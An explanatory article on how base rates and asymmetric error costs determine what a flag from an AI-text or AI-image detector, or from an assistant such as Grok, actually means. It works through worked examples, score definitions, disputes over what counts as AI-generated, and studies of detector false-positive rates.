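# Base rates and asymmetric costs in AI verdicts about whether content is authentic

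## The two errors, and why prevalence decides what a flag means

People increasingly need to know whether AI made an essay, photo or video, and many use a tool to check. Some use a detector, a program built or trained for this one job. Others ask an assistant, a general-purpose AI model such as ChatGPT or Grok. Either tool can make two errors, calling authentic content AI-generated or calling AI-generated content authentic. The value of its answer depends on how often it makes each error, how common AI-generated content is among the items people check, and how much harm each error does.

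*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a biology instructor who pastes a student's homework essay, fluent and perhaps a little too orderly, into a detector. The screen shows "98% AI-generated", and the instructor has to decide whether to accuse the student. Someone reading X during a war also needs an answer when they see a shocking photograph and ask Grok, the platform's built-in assistant, whether it is real. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Many of those users wanted Grok to provide or check claims about events in the Middle East.

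A reader can be misled into rejecting a real image or trusting a fake one. After U.S. strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic. Grok made the same mistake when it insisted that a real photo of a burning building in Glasgow was AI-made, according to *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. When Full Fact (2026) tested several assistants on claims then circulating online, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models made the opposite mistake, taking a fake image of an Iranian children's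 funeral for a real photo. Google objected that the test had used out-of-date models through a developer channel.

### Four outcomes

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) describe diagnosis in general, using a radiologist looking for cancer as their example. A condition is present or absent and the decision is positive or negative, which gives four possible outcomes. Here the condition is "AI-generated", and a positive decision is a flag.

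| | The tool flags the item | The tool does not flag the item |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is AI-generated** | True positive: a correct flag | False negative: false reassurance |
| **The item is authentic** | False positive: false accusation | True negative: a correct clean result |

Developers usually publish rates calculated along the rows. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI-generated items that the tool flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of authentic items that it flags. Some developers instead give *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate. To measure any of these rates, a tester needs items whose origin is already known.

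The instructor has only a flag, which places the essay in the left-hand column, and wants to know which row it belongs in. The instructor therefore needs the *positive predictive value*, the probability that a flagged item is AI-generated. Its counterpart in the right-hand column is the *negative predictive value*, the probability that an unflagged item is authentic.

Getting from the rows to the columns also requires the *prevalence*, or *base rate*, which is the share of AI-generated items among those that people check. Prevalence determines how many items are in each row, so a small fraction of a very full row can outnumber a large fraction of a nearly empty one.

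Better engineering can reduce both errors, but only to a limit. Schnell imagines an ideal detector that uses the exact probability of every possible text under human writing and under AI writing. It would still make errors where the two distributions overlap, because a text there could have come from either source. If the sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is half the overlap. Moving the threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item, only trades one kind of error for the other.

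### Ten thousand essays

Schnell's worked example uses an imaginary detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 (1%) are AI-generated, it correctly flags 95 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. So 95 of the 590 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 16%.

So with a detector most people would call 95% accurate, an instructor who accused every flagged student would be wrong about five times in six.

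If half of the essays are instead AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, so 95% of its flags are right. This percentage is different only because the proportion of AI essays has changed.

With the same two error rates, a clean result becomes less reliable as prevalence rises. At 1% prevalence, the detector leaves 9,410 essays unflagged and only 5 of them are AI-generated, so an unflagged essay is authentic 99.95% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 99% of all essays that are authentic. At 90% prevalence, the detector clears 950 of the 1,000 authentic essays but also misses 450 of the 9,000 AI-generated ones, so a clean result is right only 68% of the time.

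| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | AI essays missed | Authentic essays cleared | Clean results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5 | 9,405 | 99.95% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 250 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 50 | 99.4% | 450 | 950 | 68% |

The bottom row matters for the reader with the war photo. If a reader asks only about pictures that already look suspicious, and nine in ten of those are fakes, an assistant with these error rates will be wrong nearly a third of the time when it answers "real".

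The rule behind all of these figures is Bayes' theorem. For a flag it reads:

Pr(AI | flag) = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the share of all items that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. At 1% prevalence, that is 0.0095 divided by 0.059, or 16% again.

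Odds make the arithmetic easier to do in one's head. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a flag is 19 times as probable if the item is AI-generated as it is if the item is authentic. The odds that a flagged item is AI-generated are the odds before the check multiplied by 19. At 1% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99. At 5% prevalence, the odds after a flag are even, because out of 10,000 essays the detector makes 475 correct flags and 475 false ones. Below 5%, a flagged essay is more likely to be human than AI-generated.

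The 5% false-positive rate is only an illustration, and some commercial detectors do better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for the strict "AI" labels of two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Cutting the illustrative rate to 0.5% with the same sensitivity raises the positive predictive value at 1% prevalence from 16% to about 66%. But that value falls back to 16% if only one essay in a thousand is AI-generated, and with any false-positive rate above zero, most flags will be wrong if prevalence is low enough.

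*HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI models on a related task, checking the citations in research papers, where bad entries are rare. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are right. DeepSeek's models catch at least 89% of the bad entries, but they also flag so many good ones that fewer than 3% of their flags are right. A GPT-5.1 flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is weak evidence at any base rate. It only doubles the odds that an entry is bad, and those odds are low to begin with. *HALLMARK* also notes that prevalence doesn't change how the tools rank. A benchmark can therefore show which checker is better without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

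### A test has to beat the base rate

Psychologists faced this problem long before there was AI text to detect. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined psychological tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict their outcomes. Clinicians could often make accurate predictions using only experience tables, which showed how common each outcome was. Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient test must therefore produce more correct decisions than these base rates would. Nobody could tell whether most tests in the literature met this standard, partly because published studies almost never reported base rates.

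Schnell's detector fails this standard at 1% prevalence. It classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 essays correctly, a *hit rate* of 95% in the terminology of Vrieze's teaching slides, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*. An instructor who assumed that every student was honest would be right about 9,900. At 50% prevalence the detector does better, with 9,500 correct compared with the instructor's 5,000.

The standard is a little harsh, because it counts every mistake as equally bad and treats each flag as a final decision. A flag that raises the probability of AI generation from 1% to 16% may be a good reason to reread the essay or talk to the student, but it is a poor reason to fail them.

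### Reading the rate backwards

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI essays that it flags, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged essays that are AI. At 1% prevalence, the first can be 95% while the second is only 16%. Statisticians call confusing the two the transposed conditional. It is also called the prosecutor's fallacy, which *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, traces to neglect of the base rate. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because the evidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent, the defendant is very unlikely to be innocent. A teacher makes the same mistake by reasoning that because the detector flags only 5% of human essays, there is only a 5% chance that a human wrote a flagged essay, when in Schnell's first example the chance is 84%.

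People confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value partly, surely, because of the wording, and perhaps partly because of how they meet these tools. On a test collection that is half AI and half human, a detector that errs 5% of the time in each direction has a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 95%, so the confusion does no harm and nobody notices it. In a classroom where few students cheat, the positive predictive value is lower. The sales material may well list the detector's error rates, but the prevalence in that classroom appears nowhere. And when an essay reads like a chatbot's work, people tend to judge it by that resemblance, without considering how many honest students write the same way.

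Meehl and Rosen noticed that their own colleagues treated the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy. Later experiments found the same habit, but mostly with hypothetical problems, which left open whether people do better when they are trying to be right about something real. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) addressed this with participants who were trying to be accurate and who supplied the base rates themselves. They still gave matching answers for "how likely is B given A" and "how likely is A given B" while giving different figures for how common A and B were. Those answers can't all be true, because if the two conditional probabilities are equal and not zero, A and B must be equally common.

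Medical training doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a question that the researcher David Eddy asked an informal group of about 100 physicians. A patient with a 1% risk of breast cancer has a mammogram that indicates cancer. Mammograms catch 79.2% of cancers and correctly clear 90.4% of healthy patients, so the probability that she has cancer is 7.7%. Eddy reported base-rate error in the physicians' answers. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees. In one of its examples, a suspected wrist fracture has a prior probability of 5%, and a positive scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity raises that to only about 15%. There is little reason to expect a biology instructor to interpret a flagged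 essay more accurately.

### What the percentage on the screen measures

So far the detector has only flagged essays or left them alone. But the instructor's screen showed a number, 98%, which most people would take as the probability that AI wrote the essay. Schnell writes that it could instead be a transformed model score, a percentile against some reference collection, the fraction of sentences that look AI-like, or a measure of similarity.

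The companies' own help pages show that a 98% score from Turnitin and a 98% score from GPTZero are different quantities, and that neither is the probability that a particular student cheated. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model. This is not necessarily a percentage of the whole submission, as Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* explains. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) also describes a share of the document, but includes AI-assisted writing, so a score of 30% on a ten-page paper likely means that about three pages are AI-generated or AI-assisted. A GPTZero help page from October 2026 describes its score as the model's confidence in the class (AI, Mixed or Human) that it assigns to the entire text.

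GPTZero has itself pointed out that "50%" could mean an even chance that a text is AI-generated or a text that is half AI-generated. Users do confuse the two. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a university help page, tells staff that a higher score makes it more likely that a submission was AI-generated or manipulated, which treats an amount of text as a likelihood. Professional fact-checkers also risk misreading scores. EDMO's *The First AI War*, an account of false claims in the conflict between Iran and Israel, gives a detection tool's result on an image of a supposedly downed F-35 as "98% certainty". That wording is right only if the tool's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 98 in every 100 such images with that score are AI-generated.

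GPTZero attaches an error rate of less than 2% to its "highly confident" results, which is closer to what an instructor wants to know, but any such rate depends on the mix of texts used to calculate it. Schnell warns that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not give calibrated probabilities in a classroom with a different mix. Suppose an essay from a half-and-half collection has a 98% probability of being AI-generated. The odds are 49 to 1, and since the prior odds were even, the evidence in the essay has a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-generated, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%.

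A display of "100%" calls for even more caution. Schnell shows that the true probability can reach 100% only if a human could not possibly have written the text, so it is not enough for the text to be unusual or suspiciously polished.

### Detectors, assistants and records of origin

The arithmetic is the same for any tool, but the inputs are much easier to get for a detector than for an assistant. A detector usually works from the item alone and returns a score, so a tester can fix a threshold, run a large collection through it and count the errors. An assistant replies in prose and may look things up, and its performance can vary so much that it is hard to give it a single sensitivity figure. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes gave accurate answers about war content and cited professional fact-checkers, but at other times failed to identify manipulated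 material. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* found that Grok's answers also changed with the wording or language of the question.

Assistants can also decline to choose, an answer for which the table of four outcomes has no column. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports how four assistants responded to one altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

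Watermark and provenance checks look for a signal or signed record that someone attached to the content, instead of judging how it looks or reads. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* traced a fake picture to OpenAI's tools through a watermark in the file. But a valid provenance record can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture happened, as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*.

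## Deciding what counts as authentic before judging it

Before anyone can measure a detector's error rates, they have to decide which test items count as AI-generated. That is easy for an essay that ChatGPT wrote from a one-line prompt, but much harder for one that a student drafted, a chatbot tidied and the student then revised. If the testers change their definition, the detector's error rates change even though its answers about the essays stay the same.

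### Words, drafts and ideas

Schnell imagines several writers who all use AI. One writes an essay unaided and then has a chatbot fix the grammar. Another gets an outline from the chatbot and does all the writing. A third gives the chatbot an argument, gets a full draft back and reworks all of it. Four plausible definitions of "AI-generated" classify these essays differently.

| An essay is AI-generated if... | Grammar corrected | Outline supplied | Machine draft rebuilt |
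|---|---|---|---|
| any machine-produced words remain | Yes | No | Probably |
| a machine produced most of the words | No | No | Depends how much survives |
| a machine wrote the first draft | No | No | Yes |
| a machine supplied the structure or main argument | No | Yes | No |

A fifth definition depends on whether the writer could have produced the work without AI, which counting words cannot determine. Schnell's own article is also hard to classify, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and generated parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections and corrected the mathematics.

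Anyone who builds a test collection has to pick a definition, even if they never state it. Schnell writes this as *Y* = *g*(*Z*), where *Z* is the full history of how a text came about, *g* is the labelling rule and *Y* is the label, "AI" or "human". The detector receives only the finished text and predicts *Y*. It can predict *Y* very accurately and still be useless to an instructor whose own rule differs from *g*.

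Researchers use different rules to classify AI-assisted writing. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), a news article that a model has heavily rewritten counts as "High AI-involved" if the model kept all the facts. It counts as fully AI-generated only if the model also planned the content. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) study peer reviews. Some conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, while others allow it only for polishing. In one of the study's categories, a model expands a reviewer's main points from about 163 words on average to about 679. Saha and colleagues think "mixed" describes these reviews best, but count them as violations of a polishing-only policy because the model elaborated on the points. A reviewer quoted in *Use and Effects of LLMs in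 Peer Review* (2026) drew a similar line, advising colleagues "to separate judgment from expression" and use AI only for the wording.

### Photographs that a phone has already altered

Detector researchers have mostly treated an image as fake if an algorithm generated or altered it, and as real otherwise. Keuper and Keuper argue in *Deepfakes* (2025) that phones have made this definition unworkable. People take more than 90% of photographs with smartphones, which typically merge several exposures using neural networks closely related to image generators. Taken literally, the old definition makes most family snapshots fake. They would rather ask whether somebody altered the image with harmful intent. But intent is hard to infer from pixels, and the same edit can be harmless in one picture and deceptive in another. They admit they cannot suggest, even vaguely, which enhancements should count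 as leaving reality unaltered.

*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), which tests detectors on phone photos, uses a more practical rule. It counts an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. Under this rule a night-mode photo is real, and a detector that flags it as fake is wrong.

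This rule works for most photos, but its two halves can conflict. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) describe a licence plate too distant for the phone's lens to resolve. The phone's AI zoom sharpens it and turns an R and an M into an A and an N. In other examples, AI enhancement changes the direction of a person's gaze or leaves a QR code unreadable. The licence-plate photo is a camera capture of a physical scene, but a model invented part of it. The answer to somebody asking whether the photo came straight from a phone is yes, but somebody trying to identify the car should be told not to trust the letters.

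In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the two labels with four: camera-captured, retouched, locally tampered and fully synthetic. They don't claim that these cover every case, since people often combine edits. More usefully, they point out that a modified image need not be false, and that whether an edit is acceptable depends on the claim, the context and the policy. Readers who doubted the photograph of graves in Minab wanted to know whether the graves existed. Brightening the picture would not have misled them about that, but adding a row of graves would have. A fully AI-generated image need not mislead anyone about events either. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection for testing image detectors, includes a fashion campaign that the retailer Mango disclosed as AI-generated and that makes no factual claim about the news.

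European regulators have had to define which uses of AI require content to be marked, and their definition has changed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, with an exception for standard editing. An early draft of the accompanying code of practice distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the second draft dropped the distinction, as the European Commission announced in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). According to the law firm Covington, draft guidelines treated grammar correction, noise reduction and minor colour changes as standard editing, but treated translation, object removal and the colouring of black-and-white photos as substantive. The final guidelines exempt AI translations, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so a machine-translated article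 that would have needed a mark under the draft does not need one.

### From resemblance to a broken rule

Even with a clear definition, a flag does not by itself establish misconduct. Schnell lists four claims, each stronger than the one before: the text resembles AI writing, an AI source produced it, a particular person used AI, and that person broke a rule.

The detector's flag supports only the claim that the essay resembles AI writing. The biology instructor needs more to conclude that an AI system produced it, namely the detector's error rates on similar essays and some idea of how common AI-generated essays are in the class, because people write orderly prose too. Concluding that this student used AI requires evidence of how the student worked, such as drafts, notes, an editing history or a conversation about the argument, since a tutor may have run the essay through a chatbot without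 telling the student. The instructor can conclude that the student cheated only after learning what the student used AI for and what the course allowed. Schnell points out that a student who is undoubtedly the author of an essay may still have used forbidden help, and that using a permitted grammar tool doesn't stop a student from being the author.

Leaving aside mere resemblance, each claim includes the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one. As an invented example, suppose that after the flag there is a 90% chance that AI produced some of the text. If it did, there is a 90% chance that the student was responsible, and if the student was, there is a 50% chance that the use was forbidden. The probability of cheating is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. An instructor who treats the flag as proof of cheating is in effect setting the second and third of those chances to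 100%.

A picture editor has to take the same steps with a suspicious photo. A detector may have found real traces of a neural network when the photographer only used the phone's night mode.

### Is a lightly edited abstract a false positive?

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, show how much an error rate can depend on the definition. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. 306 dated from 2013–2015, before chatbots could have helped, and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined while consulting the full article, and one written from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored every version, and Karr and colleagues counted a score of 0.50 or more as a flag.

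| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither tool flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the same abstracts after Gemini refined them. If any AI rewriting makes a text AI-generated, 64% is Pangram's sensitivity, and it missed the other 36%. If the abstracts still belong to the scientists who did the research and made the claims, 64% is Pangram's false positive rate. Karr and colleagues report both readings and warn against combining them in one table of errors, because the same texts have opposite labels under the two readings.

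Karr and colleagues' conclusion that detectors "punish acceptable AI-assisted editing" is stronger than their experiment supports. They told Gemini to make each abstract sound better and more human-like, and to make at least some changes. Many rules that allow proofreading would forbid such edits, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test grammar-only correction.

Gentler editing seems to produce far fewer flags. Saha and colleagues took peer reviews written before ChatGPT and asked models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the meaning. They discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. These rates may be lower than Karr's partly because both tools could also label a review "Mixed", which Saha and colleagues did not count in these percentages. The prompt also mattered,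 because the tools labelled significantly more reviews "AI" when it did not explicitly tell the model to preserve the content.

The flags on the 2023–2025 originals are harder to interpret. The experimenters had not altered these published abstracts, but nobody knows which of their authors had used AI, so the flag rates of 14.9% and 8.9% are not necessarily false-positive rates. If none had, Pangram's false-positive rate on recent abstracts is 14.9%. But Pangram would also flag 14.9% if about 19% of authors had refined their abstracts with AI, and it caught 80% of those and never flagged unaided writing. The data fit both explanations and anything in between.

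Differences between fields don't settle whether the flags are correct. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology originals but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. Higher scores went with long words and academic vocabulary, so the detectors may have been reacting to the style of the humanities, but style alone doesn't explain the flags, because theology abstracts from 2013–2015 drew none. Theologians may now use AI more than chemists do, or may have picked up its phrasing. The detectors may also have seen some of the older texts in training, which would make the 0% rate misleadingly low. Saha and colleagues raise this possibility about their own collection.

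Karr and colleagues also found that both tools almost always fail against deliberate disguise, so a clean result does not prove that a student was honest.

### Separating what happened from what the rules allow

In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues propose separating a text's *genesis*, the factual record of who or what produced each word and in response to which prompt, from the *normative standard*, the choice of which AI use is acceptable. In their framework, a definition of "AI-generated" consists of a way of dividing the text into pieces and a rule for labelling each piece. They found five such definitions in earlier research and added two.

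The most common definition labels a whole document AI if the share of AI-generated words reaches some threshold. Others label each sentence or mark the boundaries between human and AI passages. An *intent-based* definition counts an AI-generated sentence only if its prompt asked for something forbidden, and a *content-based* one counts it only if the sentence contains something forbidden, such as a key argument. The remaining two apply regardless of who wrote the text, and compare it with a body of human writing, either in general or by the same author.

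To test detectors against these definitions, the researchers needed texts whose origins they knew. They had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every edit, prompt and AI reply. They kept 362 texts, some written without AI for comparison. On average, AI had produced about half of the words, and the text switched between human and AI writing about 23 times, so a single label describes such a text poorly.

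GPTZero and Pangram did well at detecting whether AI had produced at least half of a document, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. Under an intent-based definition that allowed only language polishing, their scores fell to 0.26 and 0.25.

The false-positive rates help explain the drop. When every mostly AI-generated sentence counted as AI, GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of the human sentences and Pangram 34%. Under the polishing rule, these rates rose to 54% and 60%. The tools' answers had not changed, but sentences that AI had only polished now counted as human, so every flag on them became an error. The exact figures deserve some caution, because another language model decided which prompts were acceptable (it agreed well with human annotators) and sentences GPTZero left unlabeled counted as mistakes. The test is also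 harsh for products that have no access to the prompts, but an instructor who allows polishing and forbids ghostwriting needs them to make this distinction.

The share of AI-written words required to label a whole document "AI" also affects a detector's measured performance. Dycke and colleagues tested thresholds from 10% to 50%, all of which they consider plausible, using a simple detector based on how predictable the wording is. Its F1 score varied by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on another collection.

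### One essay under three rules

A student writes an essay alone and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar and smooth the sentences. A detector flags the essay, and the student readily explains what happened. Whether the flag is right depends on whether the course counts an essay edited this way as the student's own work.

If the course forbids AI at every stage, the flag is right, because the student broke the rule. If the course allows AI to correct language but not to supply content, the flag is wrong as evidence of misconduct, and acting on it would mean falsely accusing the student. If students may use AI however they like and their grade depends on defending the argument aloud, the flag is irrelevant even if it is accurate about the wording, because the instructor has no decision to make with it.

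The same rules also change the detector's error rates for a whole class. Suppose 60 of 100 students write their essays unaided, 30 write their own and have AI refine them, and 10 have AI write the whole essay. If Pangram performs as it did on Karr's 2013–2015 abstracts, it flags none of the unaided essays, about 19 of the refined ones and all 10 of the AI-written ones.

| Course rule | The flag on this essay | Flags that point to a breach | Permitted essays flagged |
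|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | Right | 29 of 29 | 0 of 60 |
| AI may correct language only | Wrong | 10 of 29 | 19 of 90 |
| Any use of AI | Irrelevant | 0 of 29 | 29 of 100 |

If the language-only rule permits the kind of refining that Gemini did, about two in three flags under that rule fall on students who did nothing wrong. At the rates Saha and colleagues found for gentler polishing, Pangram would flag only about one of the 30 refined essays, and about ten in eleven flags would point to a real breach. An instructor who sees only the flag cannot tell which of these cases describes their class.

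## Measuring a dedicated detector's error rates

After deciding what counts as AI-generated, the biology instructor needs to know how often the detector is wrong about essays like the ones in the pile. Detector companies tend to advertise a single accuracy figure, which combines the two error rates and may come from tests on material very different from biology essays.

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which had advertised its text detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. In its complaint the FTC alleged that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model behind the product. The company used a publicly available model called roberta-academic-detector, whose name suggests it was intended for academic text. The model may well have been good at that, but Workado's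 customers were submitting marketing copy, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is right depends on what the 53% measures, which the agency described in two ways. Its press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but its published analysis gives it as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. Under the second description, 53% is a sensitivity, and comparing it with a coin toss also requires the false-positive rate. For example, a detector that flagged 53% of AI text and 1% of human text would do far better than a coin toss.

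The order became final on August 28, 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It bars Workado from making claims about how well any AI detector works, including one for images or video, unless the company has competent and reliable evidence at the time. But the order binds only Workado, so customers of other companies still have to check such claims themselves.

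### Genre, length and threshold

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the authentic items it checks as much as on the detector. If the detector tends to give high scores to some kind of honest writing, people who write that way will face a high false-positive rate even when the average rate over all honest writing is tiny.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how much the rate varies. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They tested three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and an open-source one, RoBERTa, whose developers had tuned it on output from GPT-2, a much older model. The last four columns of the table give false-positive rates.

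| Genre | Human passages | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |

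RoBERTa flagged too much human writing to be suitable for this purpose. The commercial detectors did well, but each had its highest false-positive rate on one of the two kinds of short review, probably partly because short passages give a detector less text to analyze. In passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates as high as 3.3% for GPTZero and 2.5% for Pangram, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai gave no score for some of these passages.

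GPTZero's false-positive rate over the whole collection is 0.7%, but half of the collection consists of novel excerpts, on which it seldom errs. A shopping site that checked only product reviews would face the 2.4% rate, and would wrongly flag about 240 of every 10,000 honest reviews instead of the roughly 70 expected from the average. The 2.4% is itself a rough estimate, based on about five errors in 200 reviews, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 6%.

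The thresholds behind the table also make the detectors look more accurate than they are. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human passages from the AI ones, then counted errors on the same passages. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no customer would know to make that change. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 for every detector and genre, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

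Sensitivity changed more. With the tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the passages by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in every genre. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of them but only 3% of those by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company could truthfully publish either set of figures. A buyer needs the figures for the threshold they will use, whether that is the company's default or one they have adjusted to keep false positives under some limit.

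The six genres in this table don't include student essays, so the instructor can't copy a rate from it. The human-written passages also come from public datasets, so some may have been in the detectors' training data.

### Testing on an archive

For many institutions, the best source of authentic writing is work they already hold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* uses applications to an American master's programme in public policy, where each applicant submits at least five essays. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so the researchers treated the essays from 2020, 2021 and 2022 as human-written and counted every flag on them as a false positive. The table gives the lowest and highest false positive rates over the three years.

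| What counts as a flag | Human essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

An instructor who forbids all use of AI would want to act on "Mixed" as well as "AI". With Pangram, or with GPTZero at any confidence level, this makes the false-positive rate many times higher than acting on "AI" alone. It might still be worth it where AI use is common. In 2025, counting "Mixed" raised the share of essays that Pangram flagged from 23% to 35%. That increase is far larger than the false-positive rate, so most of the extra flags were probably right. In a class where hardly anyone used AI, most of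 the extra flags would be wrong.

The right-hand column is higher because every applicant submitted several essays, any of which could be falsely flagged. If each of five essays has a 2.8% chance of a false flag, and the chances are independent, 13% of honest applicants will have at least one. The study found 11.9%. The rate per student is therefore the relevant one for an instructor who checks every assignment over a year, because a rate that sounds negligible for one essay can mean that one honest student in ten has to answer an accusation.

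Pangram's false positive rates were highest for the 2022 applications. The increase from 2021 is too large to be due to chance, and the study doesn't explain it. Perhaps a few applicants already used AI writing tools, in which case some of these "false" positives were correct. Authentic writing may also have become more like the text Pangram scores as AI. If so, testing Pangram on an archive from 2020 would underestimate its current false positive rate.

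The form in which a text is submitted can also affect the detector's label. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed leftover formatting, page headers and the essay questions themselves from the files. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, including 865 that went from AI to something else. An instructor who tests the detector on clean text and then uploads whole files with the assignment sheet at the top is relying on an error rate measured on different material.

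The instructor can use the same method with homework from before ChatGPT, if the assignments were similar. If there is no archive, the instructor can use essays that students write under supervision, though people write differently under a time limit. A picture editor can ask photographers for originals and compress them as a social network would, because the pictures that need checking have usually been compressed that way. Testers should fix the tool's version and threshold before starting, and count errors separately for short and long items and for each group of people whom a mistake might affect. To choose the threshold from the data, they should use half of the items and count errors on the other half.

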